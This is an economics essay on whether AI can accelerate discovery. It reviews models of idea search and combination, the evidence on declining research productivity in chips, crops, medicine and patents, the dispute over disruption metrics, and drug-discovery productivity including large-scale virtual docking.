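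This is the most encouraging result for the association argument under blind search. The gain depends on testing every idea, and it happens only once. Growth then returns to its earlier rate unless the number of tested ideas keeps growing faster than before. The world's capacity to run AI agents is growing fast enough that it might sustain such growth in the number of ideas generated, but laboratories and clinical trials are unlikely to multiply as quickly.

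Jones is uncomfortable assuming a Pareto tail, and one of the model's predictions no longer fits the data well. US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, as a constant flow of records would imply. In 2019 they received 186,000 of the 390,000 that the Patent Office granted. Jones also uses a count of breakthrough patents, defined as those whose text differed from earlier patents and resembled later ones. That count rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century, but growth in income per person didn't rise to match. The typical record must therefore have become smaller in percentage terms, as a thin tail would produce. This evidence is suggestive at best, because changes in patent law make it hard to compare patents from 2019 and 1950.

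### Ten more ingredients

Jones's alternative combines thin tails with exponential growth in the number of combinations. If every idea is a recipe, and each of N ingredients can be included or left out, there are 2^N possible recipes. Twenty ingredients make about a million recipes, and thirty about a billion. A machine that tests recipes a thousand times faster therefore covers only about ten more ingredients.

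With an exponential tail, the best recipe improves in line with ln K, which is proportional to N. Going from 20 ingredients to 30 makes it 1.5 times better, as in the table. To double that result, the machine would have to cover 60 ingredients, which means testing a billion times more recipes. The faster combinations multiply, the fewer extra ingredients a given speed-up lets the machine cover, yet people who favour the association argument usually cite the number of combinations as a reason to expect a lot from machines.

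Jones's model produces steady economic growth because the number of ingredients grows by a constant percentage a year, and researchers learn the value of every recipe the new ingredients make possible. Taken literally, this is absurd, since a hundred ingredients already make about 10³⁰ recipes. Jones replies that perhaps only the truly good ideas take time to evaluate. He recalls the economist George Akerlof asking whether most combinations aren't "like chicken ice cream", which nobody needs to taste. He also notes that chess grandmasters often find the best move without searching billions of positions, and quotes Poincaré making a similar point.

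That reply is reasonable, but it abandons blind search, because people can dismiss chicken ice cream only if they know something about chicken and ice cream. The gain also depends heavily on what the machine speeds up. Testing a thousand times more recipes may improve the best one by half, but if the machine could make researchers understand a thousand times more ingredients, well enough to dismiss bad recipes without tasting them, the best recipe would be a thousand times better, even with the same thin tail.

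*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) was already mainly about the processing of ideas. It compares research to a plant-breeding station that crosses existing varieties to make new ones, which can then be parents themselves. The number of ideas can grow quickly this way. For example, if we start with 100 ideas and 1% of all new pairs yield another idea, the 4,950 pairs give about 50 new ideas in the first round. There are about 2,000 ideas after five rounds and about 21,000 after six, but the sixth round alone requires examining 1.9 million pairs.

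No research budget grows at that rate for long, so untested pairs eventually pile up. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by our ability to generate ideas than by "our ability to process an abundance of potentially new ideas" into something usable. In his model, a machine that only proposed more pairs would add to the backlog, so one that could also test them would be far more valuable. The AI models of 2026 do some of this testing in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

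### When one idea gives a clue about another

Modeling search as drawing tickets from a drum has odd implications. The economist Tom Cunningham points out in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* that if search were really random, "a caveman is equally likely to invent the transformer" as a software engineer is. (A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's language models.) In Kortum's 1994 model, researchers can't even aim at a particular product. Real search is mostly directed, which is possible only because ideas resemble one another.

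If a machine produces its ideas in families of 100 near-copies, a billion ideas amount to about ten million independent draws, and under an exponential tail the best idea improves by a sixth instead of a half. Jones leaves correlated draws to later work, though he expects his results to hold if the correlation fades quickly. But researchers who test one member of a family also learn something about the rest, so they can skip the families that look bad.

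Cunningham's draft distinguishes three kinds of landscape, in which each point is something one could try and its elevation is how well it works. In a *random* landscape, neighbouring points are unrelated, so a searcher needs no intelligence beyond remembering where she has been. Cunningham's examples include discovering new viruses and mapping a genome, which require direct observation. In a *rugged* landscape, neighbours are similar but distant points are not, so simple arithmetic on the nearest points already tried can give the best guess about an untried one. In a *regular* landscape, a hidden pattern connects distant points, so every past result can improve the guess about every new candidate. Cunningham puts protein folding and the search for candidate drugs in this group, and expects AI to help most with these.

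A pattern in the recipes can greatly reduce the number that need to be tested. Suppose each of 20 ingredients adds or subtracts a fixed amount of quality, whatever else is in the dish. Then 21 exact tests are enough to work out the quality of all the million or so recipes. One test uses no ingredients, and the other 20 use each ingredient alone. If pairs of ingredients also interact, it takes 211 tests. If the quality of each recipe can't be predicted from the others, all of them have to be made.

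With ten more ingredients, blind search needs a thousand times more tests, about a billion. If the ingredients' effects simply add up, it takes 31 tests instead of 21, and if pairs interact, it takes 466 instead of 211. A cook who knew that the effects add up would need only ten extra tests to handle the new ingredients, while a machine searching blindly would need its entire thousandfold speed-up.

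Cunningham's claim that AI won't help at all in a random landscape is a little too strong. AI can't help choose which ideas to test there, because there is no pattern to learn, but a computer can still make the tests cheaper. A program that checks millions of packings would find better ones even if good packings were scattered at random. Cunningham's notes list cheaper evaluation and better information as separate things that computers provide. He also disagrees with a view he attributes to Jeff Dean and Demis Hassabis of Google, that AI will be useful only where evaluation is cheap. A good guess about what to try is worth the most when evaluation is very expensive, as it is for drug trials and large training runs.

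### Prediction as a substitute for speed

Three economists, Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl, have built this kind of guessing into models of discovery. In the first, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, start with a stock of A ideas. One researcher has access to A^φ of them, where φ is between 0 and 1, and can therefore form Z = 2^(A^φ) combinations. Her discoveries in each period are

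b · (Z^θ − 1) / θ

where b is a constant and θ, which also runs from 0 to 1, measures how well she can turn a larger number of combinations into discoveries. As θ approaches 0, the formula becomes b · ln Z.

Suppose there are 100 ideas and φ is one half. The researcher then has access to 10 ideas, which make 1,024 combinations. If b is 1, she makes 6.9 discoveries when θ is 0, 10 when it is 0.1, 62 when it is 0.5, and 1,023 when it is 1. At the low end, she is like someone who changes one element at a time in a combination that works, so she has only about as many options as she has ideas. Agrawal and colleagues treat better AI prediction as a rise in θ. In this example, raising θ from 0.1 to 0.5 increases her discoveries about sixfold, even though she still has the same 10 ideas to combine.

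AI can also raise φ by helping her find relevant papers. In the model, this permanently raises economic growth. If the population grows 1% a year and researchers never duplicate each other's work, increasing φ from 0.5 to 0.6 raises long-run growth from 2% a year to 2.5%.

The effect of prediction fades only because Agrawal and colleagues assume that θ falls back to 0 as knowledge accumulates. They reason that the number of combinations must eventually overwhelm any method of predicting which ones will work. Under this assumption, AI speeds up growth for a while but leaves the long-run rate unchanged. If θ settled at any positive value instead, however small, growth would eventually accelerate without limit. They find their assumption appealing partly because it avoids that outcome. We can use the model to see what depends on θ, but not to learn where θ will end up.

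Cunningham sees little need for intelligence on rugged landscapes, while Agrawal and colleagues think deep learning may be especially valuable there, but they mean different things by "rugged". Cunningham means a landscape with no long-distance pattern. Agrawal and colleagues follow the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who calls a landscape rugged when the effect of each element depends on many others. Such interactions can be too complex for a person to grasp intuitively and still follow rules that a neural network could learn. But if every element interacted freely with every other, the landscape would again be random, with nothing for the network to learn.

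The 2018 model has no separate cost for testing. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, add one, and object that Jones's approach depends on evaluating a vast set of possibilities exhaustively. Their searcher works as follows:

1. A predictive model, which may be a person's intuition or an AI, gives every candidate a probability of success.
2. The searcher ranks the candidates and tests the most promising first.
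3. She stops at the first success, or when the next candidate's expected payoff is less than the cost of the test.

Choosing better candidates can bring more discoveries with fewer tests. Suppose a laboratory can run up to 20 tests and stops at its first success. If each of its top 20 candidates has a 1% chance of success, it has an 18% chance of finding something and runs about 18 tests on average. If each has a 5% chance, the laboratory succeeds 64% of the time and runs only about 13 tests on average. To reach 64% with the original candidates, it would need just over 100 tests.

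That isn't guaranteed, because a sharper predictor may show that most of the remaining candidates aren't worth testing. The searcher then stops sooner and sometimes misses a success that a rival with a cruder predictor would have found. The order of testing can also change when successes vary in value. If two candidates have the same expected payoff and cost, the searcher should test the long shot first, because a big win lets her end the search. Ranking by probability alone would leave the long shots until last.

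A simple formula compares better choice with more candidates. Suppose a machine scores K candidates and a laboratory tests only the one with the highest score. If scores and true quality both follow bell curves, with a correlation of r between them, the chosen candidate's average quality is about

r × z_K

where z_K is the best of K draws from the normal row of the table, in standard deviations above the mean. (Plant breeders use a similar rule to work out how much they will gain from selection.) With r at 0.5, the top scorer among a million candidates is 2.4 standard deviations above average, and the top scorer among a billion is 3.0. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.63 would do as much as the extra 999 million candidates. When r is 0, as in a random landscape, the size of the pile makes no difference.

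Having both is better still. With r at 0.6 and a billion candidates, the one with the highest predicted score averages 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of a thousand candidates tested at random averages about 3.1. This is the strongest reply to the worry that slow laboratories make fast idea generation pointless, because a laboratory would need to test almost none of the candidates. But the predictor has to work for unusual candidates, and a correlation measured on ordinary ones may not hold at the extremes. The top score in a billion could easily belong to a candidate that the predictor has badly misjudged.

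In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) divide research into four stages: generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs, and testing. They multiply the productivity of the stages together, so a weak stage lowers the total, but the formula can still overstate how much machines would add. If one stage became a thousand times more productive and the others stayed the same, total output would rise a thousandfold, which can't be right for a laboratory that is already running every test it can.

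In most fields, better prediction comes from earlier tests. Agrawal and colleagues discuss this in the 2023 paper. A laboratory that always tests the highest-ranked candidate learns mostly about the region it already favours. It may do better in the long run if it also tests some candidates that will probably fail, in regions where it has little data, so that the predictor makes fewer mistakes about the next billion candidates.

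## Has human research become less productive as effort has grown?

If a shortage of researchers were the only limit on discovery, more researchers would bring proportionally more discoveries, and the past century has come close to testing this. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, the United States raised its research effort about 23-fold, yet its productivity grew more slowly at the end of that period than at the start. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) looked for the same pattern in individual technologies and found it in nearly all of them. (This is Charles Jones, who also built the recipe model.) The final version, published in 2020, is now the usual reference for the claim that research is getting harder.

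### Counting researchers by their pay

An *idea production function* is an equation that gives the growth of knowledge from the research effort and the knowledge already held. The simplest version, which the economist Paul Romer made famous in 1990, is

growth of A = αS

where A is the level of knowledge, S is research effort, and α is research productivity (not the Pareto exponent this time). Growth here means percentage growth. If α is constant, a fixed number of researchers can keep knowledge growing at a fixed percentage forever, and twice as many researchers will make it grow twice as fast. Bloom and colleagues divide growth by effort in each period to see whether α has in fact stayed constant.

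Firms report research spending in dollars, so Bloom and colleagues divide it by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. A laboratory that spends $10 million when graduates earn $50,000 has 200 "effective researchers". If its budget and graduate pay both triple, it still has 200. If they adjusted for consumer prices instead, the measured research input from the same 200 people would grow as the country got richer, and their productivity would seem to fall even if their output hadn't changed. Dividing by pay also helps account for weaker scientists if a growing profession takes them on, because employers pay them less and so they count for less.

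Spending on equipment counts as the number of researchers the same money could have hired. This convention will work badly for AI because it counts $150,000 of compute as one or two graduates, however much thinking the money buys, and the price of that thinking has been falling about 13-fold a year.

Measuring output in percentages is more contentious. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, growing about three million-fold, while the number of effective researchers rose 18-fold. The number of transistors added to a chip each year therefore rose about 165,000-fold per researcher, while percentage growth per researcher fell 18-fold. Bloom and colleagues admit that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

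What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* illustrates the objection with recipes. A cook who invents one a year adds 10% to a stock of ten but only 1% to a stock of a hundred, although inventing has become no harder. It replies that this is already accounted for in the growth models, in which researchers' tools improve along with the economy, so the same number of people should be able to add more each year. The choice between percentages and absolute amounts matters much less for crops than for chips. Crop yields only doubled between 1960 and 2015, so counting bushels instead of percentages would change the result by a factor of about two.

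### Chips, corn and cancer

Bloom and colleagues applied the method to cases where they could measure both effort and results.

| Case | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Corn yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5-fold | 12-fold |
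| Cotton yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | none (it rose) |
| Breast cancer, clinical trials | 1975–2006 | 16-fold | 23-fold |
| Heart disease, clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold |
| Sales of listed US firms | three decades | 4-fold | 9-fold |
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

The chip figure covers 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers. Productivity fell between 8-fold and 26-fold, depending on how much of their spending counts as chip research. Chip research now has other goals too, such as saving energy, so density understates what it achieves. What's New Under the Sun accepts this, but calculates that for productivity not to have fallen, the share of chip research aimed at density would have to have dropped from 100% in 1970 to about 5% in 2015.

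For medicine, Bloom and colleagues measure output as the years of life saved by falling death rates, and effort as the number of publications or clinical trials. Papers are therefore an input here, although Simonton counted them as output. In the mid-1980s, more than eight years of life were saved per 100,000 people for each published cancer trial, but by 2006 the figure was just over one. The ratio had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so research productivity in a field can rise before it falls. Bloom and colleagues also find that the number of new drugs per unit of research effort has declined, which a later section discusses.

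The evidence from firms is weaker. A company's sales can rise for many reasons other than research, and young companies tend to grow faster than old ones, so we should expect some decline when following the same companies for thirty years, even if research stayed equally productive. What's New Under the Sun collects similar calculations for other countries, which show a decline in Germany much like the American one and a steeper one in China. Results are mixed across Japanese manufacturing industries, and research productivity rose in Germany's information services.

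Perhaps each technology becomes harder to improve while progress continues through new ones, as electricity followed steam. The figure for the whole economy is meant to account for this by including gains from every new product line, and it still implies that research productivity has halved about every 13 years. There is some evidence of such renewal within science. In *The Life Cycle of Ideas*, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) sorted 300,000 economics articles from 1950 to 2020 into 90 topics. A typical topic rose, peaked and declined while newer ones took its place, and the field's total output kept growing. But the number of authors grew 4.7% a year and the number of papers only 3.2%, so papers per author fell by almost two-thirds. Aghion and colleagues attribute this fall partly to authors publishing more in journals outside the sample.

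### The burden of knowledge

Kortum argued that research productivity fell because each record makes the next one harder to set. In 2009, the economist Benjamin Jones proposed another explanation, the *burden of knowledge*. Researchers have to learn what is already known before they can add to it, and there is more to learn every year. He found that inventors' age at first patent was rising and that research teams were getting larger.

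The years lost to longer training can't explain much of the decline on their own. Suppose a scientist reaches the frontier at 32 instead of 26 and retires at 65. She loses six of 39 productive years, or about 15%, while research productivity fell 41-fold. If the burden of knowledge explains much of that decline, most of its effect must come from specialisation. When each person masters a narrower area, a project needs more people, and they may all miss a useful link between two areas.

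A language model avoids much of this, because every copy starts with knowledge of all the fields a whole team would cover. But it lacks knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as the knack of getting a difficult experiment to work, and it has to look up anything published after its training ended. And, as Patel complained, a model that has read about two fields may still miss the link between them.

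How much this would help depends on how much of the decline the burden explains, and the figures from Bloom and colleagues can't separate it from Kortum's explanation. Machine learning offers a hint because it is a young field whose frontier newcomers can reach fairly quickly, so its burden should be light. Yet a 2020 thesis by Tamay Besiroglu, which What's New Under the Sun summarises, found that research effort in computer vision had grown about tenfold without visibly faster progress on standard tests. That looks more like a shortage of good ideas than a shortage of learning, and reading everything would not give a machine more good ideas to find.

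### A thousand times the effort

To fit their results, Bloom and colleagues use a production function in which research gets harder as knowledge grows:

growth of A = αS / A^β

A larger β means that research gets harder faster. For growth to stay constant, A^β has to grow as fast as S, so

growth of A = (growth of S) / β

This is Kortum's equation with β in place of his Pareto exponent. American productivity has grown about 1.5% a year while research productivity has fallen about 5% a year, so β is a little over 3. The estimate in the 2017 version of the study is 3.4.

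Now suppose machines multiplied research effort by a thousand overnight, and effort then went on growing at its old rate of about 5% a year. At first the growth rate would be a thousand times higher, and A would more than triple within a year. But once A has tripled, A^3.4 is 42 times larger, so growth has already dropped to about a fortieth of its peak. After ten years it would be 3.7% a year, and after thirty years 1.9%. In the long run A would be

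1000^(1/3.4) ≈ 7.6

times what it would otherwise have been, and growth would be back at 1.5%. That equals about 135 years of ordinary progress, close to the 154 years from Kortum's model.

If research effort jumped a thousandfold and then stayed flat, growth would fall below its original 1.5% after about 20 years. Keeping growth at 3% would require research effort to increase by about 10% a year indefinitely.

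The gain varies enormously between the cases that Bloom and colleagues studied:

| Case | β | Gain in A from 1,000 times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 0.2 | 10¹⁵-fold |
| Sales of listed firms | 1.1 | 530-fold |
| Cotton yields, seed research only | 2.5 | 16-fold |
| Whole US economy | 3.4 | 7.6-fold |
| Soybean yields, seed research only | 6.3 | 3.0-fold |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 7.2 | 2.6-fold |

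The chip result is physically impossible, so we should put little trust in the equation this far outside the range of the data. Chips have the smallest β in the table, yet their research productivity fell quickly because chip makers increased their effort so fast that they rapidly used up easy improvements. A gain of 10¹⁵ is about 50 doublings, or a century of Moore's law. Measured in years of ordinary progress, then, chips would gain somewhat less than the economy as a whole.

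This assumes that a thousand times the effort is a thousand times as useful. Bloom and colleagues ignore duplicated work in their main estimates, partly because they expect it to matter less when research grows slowly. They accept that duplication could matter if somebody tried to double research within a year, and a thousandfold jump would be far more abrupt. S also includes laboratories, materials and trials, so a machine that only generated ideas would multiply only part of S.

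### Counting patents instead

Bloom and colleagues infer the number of ideas from growth rather than counting ideas directly. This can mislead, as a farming example in the magazine Asterisk shows. If researchers keep producing better seeds but farmers don't hear of them or don't dare to plant them, yields will stagnate and it will look as if the researchers had failed.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) examines separately how many patents firms get from their research and how much growth accompanies those patents. It links US Census records on private employers to patents from 1977 onwards.

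Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose to about 1.5 times their initial level by the 2010s. The ratio fell among listed companies, which may explain why earlier studies reached gloomier conclusions. Fort and colleagues also compared each firm with itself over time. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its research spending by 10% could expect about 2.5% more patents. By the 2010s, it could expect about 4.6% more. They also tested whether patenting had declined across all firms after accounting for research effort. Of 18 versions of this test, using different measures of patents and effort, only two showed a clear decline.

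The different ways the two studies adjust spending don't explain their disagreement. Fort and colleagues use consumer prices. Graduates' pay has generally risen faster than prices, so dividing spending by pay instead would make patents per researcher look even better.

Fort and colleagues found no weakening in the second step either. In the first five years, sales per worker grew 1.2 percentage points faster at firms whose stock of patents grew 10 points faster. In the last five years, they grew 3.7 points faster for the same difference in patent growth. The part of growth that patents, firm size and firm age don't explain did decline after the early 2000s. The researchers conclude that firms' innovative efforts still sustain growth as much as they did four decades ago, and suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas.

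### Is a patent an idea?

The argument depends heavily on patents measuring ideas well. Firms keep some inventions secret, many patents are nearly worthless, and patent law and patent office practice have changed. Fort and colleagues try to account for quality by counting citations from other firms and by counting breakthrough patents, which are identified by their distinctive wording, as in Jones's count. Both counts rose per research dollar over the whole period, but the breakthrough count rose sharply during the personal computer and internet boom and then fell back. A new field brings new vocabulary, so its early patents may count as breakthroughs partly because everyone later used the same words. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents also fell from 73% to 12%, so the comparison over time is partly between machines and software.

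Asterisk reports that an earlier version of the study also found that the stock market value of the average patent has fallen. Asterisk interprets this to mean that firms make better technology than before but the market rewards it less. It could just as naturally mean that firms get more patents from each dollar because each patent contains less. Fort and colleagues respond that patents have not become a weaker predictor of growth, as they would have if their quality had deteriorated.

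That answer is incomplete because Fort and colleagues link percentage growth in a firm's stock of patents to percentage growth in its sales. A firm with 100 patents needs ten more for its stock to grow by 10%, while a firm with 1,000 needs a hundred. If 10% more patents bring the same sales growth to both, each new patent adds a tenth as much to the larger firm's growth rate. Fort and colleagues point out that more patents per dollar needn't make the stock grow faster, and it is growth in the stock that predicts growth in sales.

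A difference in what the studies measure may reconcile much of the evidence. Bloom and colleagues measure the cost of keeping knowledge growing at a given percentage rate, while Fort and colleagues measure the cost of adding another patent. Real research spending almost tripled over the period. For research productivity to count as constant, the first measure requires the percentage growth rate of the patent stock to have almost tripled too, while the second requires only that firms obtain almost three times as many patents a year. Fort and colleagues find that the national stock has been growing faster, with large swings, but that alone doesn't show whether its growth rate has almost tripled.

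Their explanation for weak growth also fits some cases better than others. Farmers ignoring better seeds could hold back crop yields, and strong companies keeping rivals out could hold back national productivity. But the explanation doesn't easily account for the 18-fold rise in effort behind chip density, because density measures how many transistors engineers fit on a chip and doesn't depend on market share.

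### Higher returns that don't last

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) argue in *The Rising Returns to R&D* that if research productivity at private firms were falling 8% to 10% a year, managers would have noticed and cut research spending. Instead, spending has kept growing. They used Census data on American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 to estimate how much more a firm produces when it has accumulated more research. They found that this effect has risen substantially and that the return on an extra dollar of research has doubled since the 1970s.

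The point about managers is weaker than it looks. Bloom and colleagues argue that firms keep paying for chip research as it gets harder because demand for better chips has grown so fast that the gains are still worth the cost. The return in dollars can rise while the rate of technical improvement falls if each improvement sells to a bigger market.

Ando and colleagues then ask why returns stayed so high, since firms would normally keep adding research until the extra return just covered its cost. Interest rates and the after-tax cost of research both fell, so they conclude that research must be losing value faster. A rival's better product can make years of work worthless. VisiCalc, a personal-computer spreadsheet released in 1979, soon faced more than 18 competitors, and Lotus replaced it as market leader in 1983.

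In their model, faster obsolescence leaves a firm with less useful knowledge for the same spending. A firm that spends $100 million a year can maintain a stock of research worth $1 billion if a tenth of it becomes obsolete annually, but only $500 million if a fifth does. In a later abstract, Ando and colleagues say that faster obsolescence reduces what research contributes to productivity growth, even though each addition to the stock is more effective than before.

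Research that becomes worthless to the firm that did it can still benefit others. Lotus could build on VisiCalc's idea, and customers got a better spreadsheet. Some of a firm's return on research also comes from taking business from rivals, so returns could double for firms without doubling for the country. The study is good evidence that companies can still find profitable ideas, but much weaker evidence about how fast technology as a whole advances.

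### The quarrel over disruptive papers

Researchers also dispute whether science itself has become less disruptive. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published an analysis in *Nature* of 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, and concluded that both had become far less disruptive since the middle of the twentieth century. They used the *CD index*, which runs from −1 to 1. A paper scores high if later papers cite it without citing the older work in its reference list, as though it had made that work unnecessary, and low if they cite both. If ten later papers cite a paper, and seven of them cite none of its references while three do, it scores (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. Later papers that cite only the references bring the score closer to zero.

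Under this rule, a paper with no references gets a perfect score of 1 once anyone cites it. According to The Economist, about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents in the original analysis scored 1, most of them because the database listed no references for them. Vincent Holst and colleagues randomly sampled 100 such papers and 100 such patents and found that 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did have references. The database had omitted them, and it omitted more from older work, which made that work look more disruptive than it was.

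Holst's team published this critique in *Nature* in 2026 under the title "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption". Their university, Vrije Universiteit Brussel, makes a stronger claim, that correcting the errors removes almost the entire decline. Vincent Ginis, who led the work, says it doesn't show that science is becoming more groundbreaking.

Park and his colleagues replied that they still see meaningful declines after making the suggested corrections. They also object that Holst's team relied partly on SciSciNet, a free database. They say it lists far more papers without references than the Web of Science, the main database in their own analysis. Holst's team says it reconstructed the original data and its criticism still holds. Funk says the team reconstructed the data improperly. Outsiders can't easily check who is right because the Web of Science is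 not openly available.

Alexander Petersen of the University of California, Merced, and his colleagues raise a different objection that would apply even to perfect data. As scientists publish more, there is more to cite, and reference lists get longer. A later paper with 60 references is more likely than one with 20 to include something that an earlier paper also cited, and that lowers the earlier paper's score. The average CD index should therefore fall even if science hasn't changed. Petersen's team reanalysed the data and thought disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015.

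The CD index adds little to the evidence from chips and crops that research has become less productive, because the measure itself is in doubt. It measures how scientists cite one another, and a paper can report a great discovery even if scientists keep citing earlier work.

### If the challengers are right

If Fort and colleagues are right about ideas, machines could multiply breakthroughs above a fixed bar much more than the 7.6-fold gain suggests. Research spending and patents per dollar both rose over their period, so patents grew more than in proportion to effort. If they merely kept pace with effort, a thousand times the research would bring a thousand times the patents. The comparison of each firm with itself is less generous. An elasticity of 0.48, the figure behind the 4.6% above, implies

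1000^0.48 ≈ 28

times as many patents. That leaves out whatever firms learn from each other's work, and nobody has observed a firm whose research grew anything like a thousandfold.

But those ideas might do less for living standards. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* makes this argument (Nathan Goldschlag, one of Fort's co-authors, works there). If Bloom and colleagues are right, the economy needs a large number of AI researchers, because numbers can make up for each researcher's lower productivity. But more researchers won't help if something else is holding back growth. In the estimates by Fort and colleagues, new patents account for only 27% of the sales growth of patenting firms between 1977 and 2017. A machine that multiplied patents would not affect most of the other 73%, unless it also helped firms to adopt new technology or to compete with the companies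 that already dominate their markets.

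## What happened when earlier computers and robots multiplied the candidates?

Drug companies have already increased the output of individual research steps almost a thousandfold. In the 1980s and 1990s, chemists developed combinatorial chemistry, which makes compounds by joining sets of building blocks in every combination. It let one chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules in a year. Robots tested those molecules against proteins involved in disease, and from the mid-1990s the cost of such tests fell about tenfold. DNA sequencing, which helps researchers find proteins for drugs to target, became more than a billion times faster.

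Over the same decades, new drugs became far more expensive to develop. Scannell and Bosley estimated in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016) that research cost per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, after inflation, so the number of new drugs per billion dollars halved about every nine years. Jack Scannell and three colleagues had named this trend Eroom's law in 2012, spelling "Moore" backwards to contrast it with Moore's law.

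According to the OECD's *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, the US regulator approved 20 to 30 drugs a year until about 2010 and has approved roughly twice as many since. Spending grew much faster, so the number of drugs approved per dollar fell. Some of the reasons have nothing to do with robots. Generic drugs now fill over 90% of American prescriptions, up from about a third in 1994, so a new drug has to improve on medicines that are already very good and cheap. Doctors in the 1950s also experimented on patients in ways that would horrify people today. The decline might have been even steeper without the new machines.

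Drug candidates fail in clinical trials more often than they did in the 1970s. If companies had used the extra chemistry to choose better candidates, the failure rate would probably have fallen.

### Has the trend turned?

Drugs per dollar stopped falling around 2010 and then rose a little, though the OECD essay calls the rise modest beside the earlier fall. Part of the rise came from drugs for rare diseases, which have fewer eligible patients. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) covers the 200 largest companies and more than 80,000 trials between 2012 and 2023. It puts the cost of a novel drug above $3.5 billion and describes the recent trend as stabilisation.

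A few very profitable drugs can raise financial returns without drugs becoming any easier to discover. The consultancy Deloitte estimates that large drug companies' expected annual return on research rose from 4.3% in 2023 to 7.0% in 2025, but much of that rise comes from GLP-1 drugs, the class that now dominates the treatment of obesity. Without them, Deloitte finds that the return fell from 3.8% in 2024 to 2.9% in 2025.

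According to the newest figures, in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Why Dealmaking Is Now a Survival Skill* (2026), companies added 32% fewer candidates to their pipelines over five years while spending 45% more on research. That could mean productivity is falling, or that companies have become stricter about which candidates they take forward. So far there is no sign of a return to 1950s productivity.

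### A better test or more candidates?

Scannell and Bosley argue that the industry multiplied the wrong thing. Their model again uses bell curves, here for a candidate's score on a laboratory test and its true value in patients. They call the correlation between the two the test's *predictive validity*. A company takes forward only the top scorers, so testing more candidates lets it be choosier. If it tests 10,000 for each one it takes forward, it can select only the top 0.01 percent.

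Suppose that one candidate in a hundred would work in patients, and that the test has a validity of 0.4. The model then gives these results:

| | Candidates tested for each one taken forward | Validity of the test | Share of those taken forward that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 0.4 | 21% |
| Ten times the testing | 100,000 | 0.4 | 28% |
| A hundred times the testing | 1,000,000 | 0.4 | 35% |
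| A slightly better test | 10,000 | 0.5 | 35% |

Raising validity by 0.1 helps as much here as a hundredfold increase in testing, though most people in the industry would consider the validity gain too small to notice and the increase in testing revolutionary. More testing barely helps when the test is very poor. At a validity of 0.1, ten times the testing raises the success rate only from 2.6% to 3.0%. With a good test, more testing can help a lot, especially if good candidates are very rare, so better tests and more testing each make the other more valuable.

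One good test can select candidates better than several weaker ones in a row. Scannell and Bosley work through a case in which a tenth of the candidates are good, each test passes the top tenth, and the tests in a series correlate with one another as strongly as with the outcome. The company screens 14 candidates for every good one it finds with a single test of validity 0.9, 33 with two tests at 0.7, and 70 with three at 0.6. The single test also lets through fewer bad candidates than either series. A second test can even make the selection worse if it mostly agrees with the first and correlates only weakly with outcomes in patients, so agreement between two tests is weak evidence that either is good.

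Scannell and Bosley suggest that validity fell because good tests dropped out of use once they had led to good drugs. Tests on animals with bacterial infections or high blood pressure predicted human responses well, so companies used them to find effective drugs, which later became cheap generics and left little profit in looking for more. Research moved on to diseases such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers, where the laboratory models are poor, and researchers keep using those models because the diseases remain uncured. By 2018, about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials, chosen with models that, according to the OECD essay, nearly everyone involved thought inadequate.

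Earlier researchers, by contrast, tested few compounds and often understood little about how the compounds worked, but they observed the effects in people, which is the most valid kind of test.

This hypothesis is hard to check. Measuring validity properly would mean giving patients a large number of untried molecules, both good and bad, which nobody can do. Scannell and Bosley admit that estimates of validity are educated guesses at best. Their model shows that a small drop in validity could have cancelled enormous gains in volume, but not that this happened. The upturn since 2010 fits their account fairly well, since it has been clearest in rare diseases and some cancers, where genetics gave researchers better models.

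### Billions of molecules that nobody has made

Increasing the number of candidates has worked better in *docking*, in which a program fits a three-dimensional model of a molecule into a pocket on a protein and scores the fit. The molecules need not exist yet. Suppliers list compounds they could make to order using familiar reactions, and these lists increased the number of readily available compounds from 3.5 million in 2016 to more than 29 billion by 2023.

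Brian Shoichet, John Irwin and their colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, have docked ever larger libraries against AmpC β-lactamase, an enzyme that bacteria use to destroy penicillin-like antibiotics. Each time, they ordered some of the high-scoring molecules and tested whether these blocked the enzyme.

| Library | Molecules made and tested | Share that worked |
|---|---|---|
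| 99 million | 44 | 11% |
| 1.7 billion | 1,521 | about twice as high |
| 13.2 billion | 241 | 44% |

*The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) compares the first two screens. The larger screen found 50 times as many inhibitors, mostly because it tested 35 times as many molecules. Hit rates were unreliable in small samples and stabilized only after several hundred tests. The 11% in the first row comes from five hits among 44 molecules, so the true rate could easily have been half or double that.

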